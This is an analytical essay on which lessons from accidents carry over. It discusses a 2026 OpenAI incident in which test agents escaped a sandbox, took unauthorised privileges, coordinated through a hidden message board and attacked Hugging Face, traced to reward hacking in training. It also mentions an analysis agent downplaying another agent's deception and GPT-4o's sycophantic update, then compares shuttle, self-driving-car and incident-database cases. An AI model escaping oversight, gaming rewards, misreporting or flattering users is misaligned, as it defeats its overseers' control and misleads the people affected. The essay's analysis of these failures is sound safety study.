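OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons and that a review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It attributes the incident mainly to a combination it calls rare and unexpected: impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

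It traces the behaviour back to training. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular update time, but the page had no control for setting it. The agent searched its environment, gained privileges it was not supposed to have and changed the time. The training system rewarded it for success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common, although the overall rate had stayed roughly flat.

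This is good evidence for a class-level cause, but it doesn't fit well with the word "rare". In the same report, OpenAI describes reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, as present in all current frontier models. The agents that started the message board in May were doing routine training tasks, not ExploitGym. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator rights over the package service using material that earlier agents had left behind. The lesson "avoid this combination of three conditions" would not have covered the May events, and possibly not the July one either. OpenAI plans stricter isolation for all high-risk runs and training against unsafe behaviour for its most capable models. These changes go much further than its explanation requires, which I take as a sign that the company expects the problem to recur in other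 forms.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, with and without the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products. Including them could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The experiment tests the effect of changing one condition, which press accounts can't do for release pressure. The results are preliminary, though, and a company that wants to measure its models' maximum capabilities will still want to run some tests without those restraints.

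OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Better detection prevents harm only if somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because its plan includes rules about who can pause a test and when staff must escalate a warning. It now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

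These are organisation-level lessons, even though they appear in a technical report. They cover authority and communication but not deadlines. The new rules may be enough if the on-call staff let the test continue in June because they misunderstood the danger. But if they let it continue because stopping it would have delayed a release, the same pressure could lead the next team to decide quickly that an alert is false.

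### The evidence for release pressure

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of pressure. Months before the incident, two employees emailed senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further safeguards. Staff also told Wired that pressure to release had crowded out safety work.

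*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes OpenAI's reply. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

The emails are valuable because employees wrote them before the outcome was known and identified the right weakness. OpenAI had mostly monitored models' reasoning during coding work inside the company, and after the incident it extended that monitoring to training runs and evaluations. The employees' class-level prediction that unmonitored tests were dangerous was therefore successful, and the executives' answer is evidence of an organisation-level reason why the weakness remained. The number of similar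 warnings that executives overrode without any harm following is unknown, since reporters had no reason to look for them.

Release pressure is also an awkward explanation for a model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol did take the same test in the same environment, and a rush to finish testing a commercial model could have weakened the sandbox for every model that used it. But nobody has published evidence that a deadline influenced the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July, the two decisions this explanation most needs to account for.

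If OpenAI habitually put speed before security, we would expect failures in unrelated parts of the company, just as the mattress retailer's habit could have damaged its payment system. There are some signs of this. According to 杨's summary, outside researchers found flaws that would have let them read employees' messages and ChatGPT users' conversations. Five people also told Reuters about staff complaints from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and said some staff had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

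The staff in the Reuters account were mainly worried about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, and good protection against spies would not necessarily keep an agent in its sandbox. If competition had been crowding out security since 2022, a rule based on it would also have flagged more than three years of earlier tests. Over those years the models became much better at hacking. Competition may well have left the sandbox weak, but the models' growing hacking ability better predicts when that weakness would start to matter.

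David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, made a broader argument when he resigned in the autumn. He wrote that the company works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him along with OpenAI's response that it continues to improve its safety measures. Like Perrow's claim, Robinson's first claim is hard to test, because a year without failures would not refute it. His second claim is easier to test, if someone keeps a consistent record of how serious the failures are.

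The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper was right, a change in July cannot explain why staff missed or tolerated the signals in May and June.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has established this. The attack could have been foreseeable at one level and not at another. On 6 July OpenAI could hardly have foreseen the particular flaw that agents would use on 8 July, but it had good reason to expect that they would look for flaws.

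### Similar failures at Anthropic and Meta

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. 杨 adds Google to the list. These disclosures weaken explanations that depend on something specific to OpenAI, such as one executive's decisions or one badly configured service. They don't rule out organisational causes, because several companies could have the same bad habits.

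OpenAI may still be worse than the others. The Times counted more "concerning" incidents there than at its rivals, according to 杨, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and long-standing critic, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but said other AI companies were not much better. The higher count could also mean OpenAI ran more tests or searched its records more thoroughly after July.

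The disclosures fit two explanations about equally well. The technical explanation is that capable agents with weakened safeguards and imperfect isolation sometimes break out. The industry-level explanation is that competition leads every company to test too fast. The leading companies share both the technology and the competitive pressure, so comparing them with one another cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

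A laboratory without commercial rivals might help distinguish the technical explanation from the competitive one. If a government institute ran the same kind of agents in the same kind of sandbox with no release deadline, we would expect escapes there too under the technical explanation, but fewer under the competitive one. A company that faces the same rivals but gives its test agents no shared services would also be a useful comparison. In the meantime, the class-level lesson has a practical advantage because a company can act on it without waiting for its competitors.

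### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI let it return twice when the first data proved inadequate. The investigators had a list of seven questions and could examine activity only from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

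METR had far more material than people could read unaided, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse it. One of those models had taken part in the incident. METR found that an analysis agent had made another agent's malicious and deceptive behaviour sound more innocent than it was, but METR had no specific evidence that this was deliberate.

The dates METR covered are the most serious limit on comparing levels. The period began on the day the tests resumed, so it left out the internal team's observation in May, the advice to continue on 27 June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July. It also ended before agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. METR could learn a great deal about how agents recruited one another and what they were trying to achieve, but it could not determine whether a deadline had influenced the people who let the agents carry on. Its findings include no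 organisational cause, but that is not evidence that there wasn't one.

METR had proposed something more ambitious in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

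METR's main questions concern the models: what motivated their misbehaviour, how training and deployment produced those motives, and whether the company's remedies would remove them. Answering them would produce better class-level lessons. Interviews are the part of the proposal most likely to reveal organisation-level lessons, if investigators ask about more than the models. Investigators would need to ask the on-call staff what they knew on 27 June, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what they thought would happen if they did. They would also need to find out who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had heard about the message board.

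Employees may be reluctant to answer. In October three former safety employees said that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that all three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Whichever side is right, other employees could reasonably want a guarantee of confidentiality before telling an outsider why a test went ahead.

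## Earlier investigations and the failures that followed

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. The seventeen years between the accidents were long enough to act on lessons at every level, whereas OpenAI had three days between discovering the takeover of its package service and the next escape. Official inquiries examined both shuttle accidents closely, so we can check which of the 1986 lessons would have applied to the loss of Columbia.

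### Challenger and Columbia

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket. The joint's seals, including a rubber O-ring, failed to hold back hot gas. The commission found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

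The Rogers Commission also strongly criticized management. It found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the joint's recent problems, or that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers later reversed that advice, although their engineers still opposed the launch. NASA and Thiokol had seen the joint malfunction repeatedly and had come to treat this as an acceptable risk. NASA was also in a hurry. According to the commission, it planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990, although the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its resources.

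The commission recommended changes to both the booster and the way NASA was run. It asked for a new joint tested over the full range of temperatures, a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, and an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster and fly again. It moved shuttle management to its headquarters and set up the safety office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. The new office therefore never had the authority the commission had asked for.

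In 2003 a different part failed. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, a suitcase-sized piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank during Columbia's launch and hit the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The board found that staff throughout the agency had tolerated foam problems without a good engineering reason, and that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had all returned since 1986. It deliberately looked beyond the technical fault because it thought that investigators who stop there leave people believing the problem is solved.

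The component-level lesson about booster joints from the 1986 Challenger accident worked. NASA flew 88 more shuttle missions, including Columbia's last, and lost none to a booster joint. But a rule about booster joints could not have helped NASA recognize the danger from foam, which led to the loss of Columbia.

A class-level rule could have covered the foam. Suppose that in 1986 someone had told NASA to flag any part that keeps behaving in ways its design does not allow, if its failure could destroy the shuttle. The foam fits that description as well as the joint does, but much else fits it too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that many parts of the shuttle behaved abnormally on every mission. If NASA had used the rule to choose which launches to stop, it might have flagged all 88, for a lift of 1. The rule would have been more useful for choosing which parts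 to study first, and its value would then have depended on how high the foam ranked.

Schedule pressure is harder to turn into a rule. An inspector who counted launches would have concluded that NASA had learned its lesson, because it averaged about six a year between 1988 and 2003. President Reagan had also ended the shuttle's role in launching private satellites. The pressure returned when NASA committed to delivering a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date. An inspector told to flag a rising flight rate would have missed this, but one told to flag missions that a fixed date depends on would have caught it.

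Since only one of the 88 launches ended in disaster, any rule that flags *K* launches including Columbia's has a lift of 88/*K*. If the pressure affected only the last 22, the lift would be 4, but 22 launches picked at random would have a one in four chance of including Columbia's and giving the same lift. The board's statement of the organisational causes, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, lists schedule pressure as one of six problems, along with others such as tight resources and shifting priorities.

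NASA learned the component-level lesson, and it also acted on much of the organisation-level lesson that the Rogers Commission had drawn. Even so, "It didn't get fixed last time," the board member Steven Wallace said of the organisational problems in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. One likely reason they persisted is that managers have to keep choosing to protect a safety office, whereas a joint needs to be redesigned only once. Over the decade before Columbia, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. The organisation-level lesson was a better guide to the second accident than the component-level one, but NASA found it much harder to keep applying.

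The reforms may also have worked better than the loss of Columbia suggests. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 launches and one in the next 88. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of losing no more than one in those 88 would have been about 13%. If the reforms had cut the risk fivefold, to 1 in 125, NASA would still have had roughly an even chance of losing at least one. So one further loss is weak evidence about whether the reforms achieved a lot or almost nothing.

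### Whether pressure explains the 1986 launch

Vaughan, who published a book on the Challenger launch decision in 1996, told Astronomy that the managers thought it was safe to fly. She rejects the simplest account of deployment pressure, in which they knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead because they were behind schedule. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes the controversial decisions as "not calculated deviance and wrongdoing" but normal by NASA's own standards.

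In Vaughan's account, engineers gradually came to accept damage to the seals, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. They found erosion after a flight, analysed it and judged it acceptable. The next flight succeeded, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and the next time they accepted a little more. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book on a US patient safety website, adds as a second cause that groups within NASA each held part of the relevant knowledge and shared too little of it.

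Schedule pressure may still have played some part under this account, since people who are behind schedule may be quicker to believe a reassuring analysis. But if nobody thought they were breaking a rule, an audit for rule-breaking would have found no problem with the flights before Challenger, and staff would probably have denied taking undue risks. A better check would have been to compare the damage NASA accepted on each flight with what the original design allowed. An engineer could have done that from the flight records without asking anyone about deadlines.

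Vaughan and the Rogers Commission also disagree about the remedy. The commission believed that officials who knew all the facts would very probably have stopped the launch. On Vaughan's account, better communication would have helped less, because many people who knew about the erosion had accepted it. The Thiokol engineers do not fit her account well, since they knew about the joint and kept objecting. Their objections are the strongest evidence that a rule about overridden warnings would have flagged the Challenger launch. It is less clear that the rule would have stopped Columbia's launch, because the concerns the board examined most closely arose during the flight.

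There is less independent evidence on these questions than the number of books suggests. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, criticises journalists and academics for relying on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mostly setting out to confirm its view that communication was bad. The Columbia board's report is not a fully independent check on Vaughan either. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter that ties the organisational causes together.

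Still, she published her theory seven years before Columbia, so she did not form it to fit that accident. But it lacks a prediction specific enough to score. If someone in 2002 had used the theory to list the faults NASA had come to accept, and had ranked them by danger, we could now check where the foam ranked.

### Uber's test car and Cruise's driverless car

The two shuttles belonged to one organisation, but two accidents involving self-driving cars from different companies can be used to check whether one company's lessons would have protected another's customers and passers-by. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco.

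The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the first crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second in case this was a false alarm or the human operator took over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In a simulation by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

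The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for several contributing failures. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Uber had no safety division and rarely reviewed the recordings from cameras pointed at its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which it said let it put more test cars on the road. Deployment pressure may explain the cut, but the NTSB mentioned no deadline or rival in its findings.

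In the Cruise crash, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her as it began to brake. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for an outside review that Cruise (2024) made public, and concluded that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too. But after stopping for an instant, the Cruise car drove on with the woman underneath it to find a better place to stop.

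Exponent found that the software had lost track of her position and recorded a frontal impact as a side impact. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software didn't recognize this. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have known that they had hit something and would have checked before moving.

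Suppose an inspector had visited Cruise in the summer of 2023 with a list of lessons from Tempe.

| Lesson from the Uber crash | Rule for the inspector | Flags Cruise? |
|---|---|---|
| Component-level | Cars running Uber's 2018 tracking software | No |
| Class-level | Cars that may act dangerously when they lose track of a person nearby | Yes |
| Organisation-level, narrow | Companies with no safety management system | No |
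| Organisation-level, broad | Companies with an inadequate safety culture | Unknown |
| Industry-level | Companies in states that require no permit for driverless cars | No |

The class-level rule covers both crashes because each car took a risky action while its software was wrong about where a person was or where she was going. Uber's car delayed braking, and Cruise's drove off. An inspector could test for this by simulating a pedestrian who disappears from the sensors beside the car. But whether the rule covers the Cruise crash depends heavily on how the investigator defined the class in 2019. "Cars that fail to brake for jaywalkers" would have been an equally natural class to draw from the Tempe crash, and it would not have led anyone to test what a car does after a collision.

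The narrow organisation-level rule comes from the NTSB's advice that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling risks. General Motors had already told investors that Cruise had one. Cruise would therefore have met the version of this rule that is easiest to check, whether or not its system worked well. The industry-level rule fails for a similar reason. The NTSB criticised Arizona for not vetting companies before they tested cars, but Cruise was operating under a California permit.

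Nobody can fill in the "unknown" from the published reviews. Exponent excluded Cruise's safety culture from its review, and Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, excluded Cruise's safety processes. Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told officials after the crash. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and it found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive. These findings are about the weeks after the crash and cannot explain why the car moved, although a company that handles disclosure badly may also handle testing badly.

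Before Cruise briefed its regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees had been told that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. In the briefings, staff tried to play a video that showed this, but they had connection problems and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise then left it out of the required one-day and ten-day written reports to the federal road safety regulator. A reader of those reports would have learned about a hit-and-run driver but not about the fault in Cruise's software.

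### GPT-4o's sycophantic update and its earlier launch

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people and also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It also published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

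The technical part is a class-level lesson. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports another explanation, from the model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

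OpenAI also described how it missed the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It followed the trial results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It now says problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

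This resembles the mattress retailer overruling its tester, except that OpenAI's managers weighed vague doubts against favourable data, and the company's account doesn't mention a deadline. A company can override a warning because it misjudges the evidence, so a rule that flags overridden warnings can also flag cases that didn't involve deployment pressure. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and has not said how many it released despite similar doubts.

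The new sycophancy test is the narrowest of OpenAI's remedies. It would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, because the training before that incident had rewarded a quite different kind of bad behaviour. A broader instruction to check what each reward encourages would have covered both problems, but it would also apply to every model that any company trains with rewards.

A separate, older complaint about GPT-4o does involve a deadline. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three anonymous sources who said members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests before the model's first launch that May. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

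OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team said that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed". Executives had agreed that if the results were alarming, they would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

Those tests looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. More time for them would not have revealed that an update eleven months later flattered people, and the article does not link the short testing period to any harm. Treating the 2024 launch and the 2025 update as one case would make it look as if pressure caused a failure. Neither episode shows this, because the alleged pressure in 2024 led to no known failure and the 2025 update had no known deadline.

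### Cases chosen because failure recurred

A second failure can show that a repair was not enough. The loss of Columbia showed that a new booster joint had not made the shuttle safe. Such pairs of failures are much less useful for learning how often repairs are enough, because people pair them only after the second failure has happened.

Suppose 100 companies each have an AI incident and repair the fault that caused it. Over the next five years, 90 have no further incident and 10 have a different one. A researcher who studies only repeat failures will find that the specific repair was insufficient in all 10 cases. Leaving out the other 90 companies, where the repair may have been sufficient, makes component-level lessons look worse than they are.

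Studying only failures also makes general lessons look better supported than they are, because such lessons are easy to fit to any pair of failures. Investigators found schedule pressure before both shuttle accidents, but they did not examine the 87 missions in between with the same care. Comparisons between companies have the same gap. An AI developer that rushes its tests without causing an accident produces no accident report, and the 2024 launch of GPT-4o is known as a possible example only because employees talked to a newspaper.

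Uber's records might have supported a better comparison. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal trip, at first with two operators and later with one. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare between the two periods, but near misses may be common enough. If operators working alone were slower to take over from the software, that would be evidence about the decision to use one operator, and Uber could have found it before the fatal crash.

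To compare lessons across companies, a researcher would have to choose the companies before knowing which will fail again, and follow them all for the same length of time. That requires records of tests and launches that went well, including rushed ones, and companies have little reason to publish those.

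## What AI incident databases show about causes

The AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026 (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). With that many cases, a researcher could in principle count how often each cause recurs instead of comparing accidents two at a time. But the public databases draw mainly on news stories, and their schemes for coding causes capture little about decisions made inside a company. The databases are useful for finding class-level lessons, but they contain very little evidence for or against organisation-level ones. They also don't list the systems that ran without an incident.

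### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 so that AI companies could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Members of the public submit reports, usually news articles, and editors decide which to include. Every entry has core fields for a title, a description, a date, the system involved, the company that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed, but not for the cause. Editors can add the cause using one of several optional classification schemes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that they do so inconsistently.

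The OECD's monitor is more automated. It uses data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups the ones about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD sorts the incidents by criteria such as country, sector, severity and type of harm. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups them into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. These labels show what happened and to whom, but not what caused it.

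The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and recodes them with MIT's own categories. If the original articles left out a cause, the tracker will lack it too. Recoding also introduces new errors. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses a language model to classify incidents and saves a short justification for each choice. The paper reports that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

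Journalists can usually find out what a chatbot told a customer, but seldom what its developers said in a meeting before launch. In a real case much like the mattress one, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the entries on this case from three databases. Its summary includes the wrong answer, the tribunal's order and the airline's promise to update the chatbot. It describes the refund policy as the chatbot's invention, but not what led the chatbot to invent one or whether anyone had objected before launch.

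Companies know more but have good reasons to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes their silence to fear of lawsuits. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank account of what went wrong against the company. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could get a lot of software fixed, but a requirement to delete withdrawn pages, for example, would not reveal that a manager had overruled a tester.

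Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not report voluntarily. Internal decisions therefore tend to become public through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, which are more likely after a serious failure at a famous company. This could make deployment pressure look more closely tied to serious failures than it is.

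### What each coding scheme can record

Four schemes for coding causes are in use or available. Applying each scheme to the mattress case shows which levels that scheme can record.

| Scheme | What the coder chooses | Probable code for the mattress case | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and a technical cause | A data fault | Class |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who caused it, whether they meant to, and when | AI, unintentional, after deployment | None clearly |
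| CSET's harm mechanisms | One or more of six routes to harm | AI failure | Very broad class |
| Ezell and colleagues' factors | System, contextual and cognitive factors | Outdated information | Component or class |

Goals, Methods and Failures is the most technical taxonomy. Coders mark each label as known or potential, which suits short and incomplete news reports. One of its labels for causes is "distributional bias", which coders gave to a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator with more information might trace such bias to the instructions a company gave its human raters. Those instructions would be more useful to fix, but they do not appear in the news.

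MIT's taxonomy includes human causes but doesn't separate component-level ones from organisation-level ones. A coder who looked further back in the mattress case could choose "human, unintentional, before deployment" for either the programmer who forgot to have old pages deleted (a component-level cause) or the manager who kept to the launch date (an organisation-level cause). We therefore can't use a count of human causes to choose between the levels.

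The six mechanisms come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, divides them into intentional and unintentional harm. The intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but does harm in the setting where it is used. For example, Starbucks' scheduling software matched staffing to expected customer numbers, which left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes.

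The label "human oversight" can sometimes include organisational causes. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and human reviewers still confirmed more than half of these as invalid. The British government then cancelled visas. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much, and notes that ETS clearly never checked the results as a whole. That missing check is an organisational cause. But the label also covers drivers who stop watching the road while their car steers itself, so a count of oversight failures mixes bad management with inattention.

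Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database and linked 89 of them to AI failures. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an existing one. If outsiders often can't identify which system was involved, they are unlikely to learn what deadline its developers were working to. Hoffmann acknowledges that evidence about companies' decision-making is generally unavailable.

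The fourth scheme, by Ezell and colleagues, has no organisational category, although they cite HFACS, the aviation scheme with two levels for management. Its appendix lists 46 possible factors in an agent's failure, from poisoned training data to badly structured commands, and none of them concerns management, staffing or release dates. The list does include time limits, but these apply to the agent's task.

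The records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep have the same gap. They include activity logs, change logs and details of the tools an agent used, which would greatly improve component-level and class-level explanations. Sidhu and colleagues add the records that an organisation-level explanation would need: who approved a system, how staff could escalate a concern, and which risks the company had knowingly accepted. If the tester's objection in the mattress case was recorded anywhere, it would be in those records.

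### Two coding studies from 2026

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) uses engineers' own reports instead of news coverage. It covers 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that supplied anonymised reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting components, have a documented root cause, and have either affected users or triggered an alert to the on-call engineer.

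Two researchers coded each incident separately and then merged their codes into 23 failure modes in five groups. Their agreement score reached 0.84 out of 1 only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. The groups were close in size, with 38 retrieval failures, 31 generation failures, 29 tool failures, 28 orchestration failures (in the software that coordinates the components) and 24 integration failures.

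The most common single failure mode, at 10.7% of incidents, was a search index that no longer matched the rest of the system. This closely resembles the mattress retailer's fault. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new model while the software that encoded users' questions kept using the old one. The system answered fluently from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Failures like this, in which every health check passes but the answers are wrong, made up 51% of the sample and took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

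Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, deliberately caused each of the 23 kinds of failure in it, and ran 100 trials with and without each safeguard. Strict checks on the type of data passing between components prevented 92% of integration failures, and quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. This experiment is better evidence for class-level remedies than any tally of causes, because the researchers changed one condition and measured the result. But the faults came from the same list of failure modes that the safeguards were meant to address, so it wasn't an out-of-sample test, and it used only one system.

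The study's inclusion rules largely determined which causes it could find. Paul and Nandy excluded organisational failures, such as having too few staff on call. They also had coders identify the boundary between components where each failure began, so the study can't show that such boundaries cause more trouble than faults inside a single model. They required a documented root cause, which excluded failures that nobody had explained and probably overrepresented the kind of cause that engineers write down.

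The leading cause differs in other samples. Paul and Nandy cite a study of 156 severe incidents at services that run AI models, in which about 60% came from the software that runs the model. In another study, of 705 failures reported by users of three open models, 45.7% came from the surrounding environment and infrastructure. These figures may all be right for their own samples, but none of them is the share of all AI incidents with a given cause.

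Popchanovska and colleagues used a much larger sample and instead coded what people reportedly did after each incident. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections (the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC) and represented each entry by one news article. A language model extracted the reported responses. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting problem removed nine more. The model then coded the remaining 6,893 entries using 32 kinds of response.

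The most common response was an investigation, reported in 2,250 entries, or about a third. The label shows only that somebody investigated or promised to, not what they found. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of entries, depending on the database. According to the paper, lawsuits and fines reach the news more readily than engineering repairs do. Anyone who inferred causes from responses would therefore overestimate how many AI incidents are fundamentally legal problems.

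This scheme can record organisation-level responses, such as changes to board oversight or protection for whistleblowers, which none of the four cause schemes can. A regulator could use it to ask how often companies respond to a failure by changing how they are run. But companies rarely announce such changes, so its figures are likely to be too low. The figures also include announced changes that companies may not have carried out.

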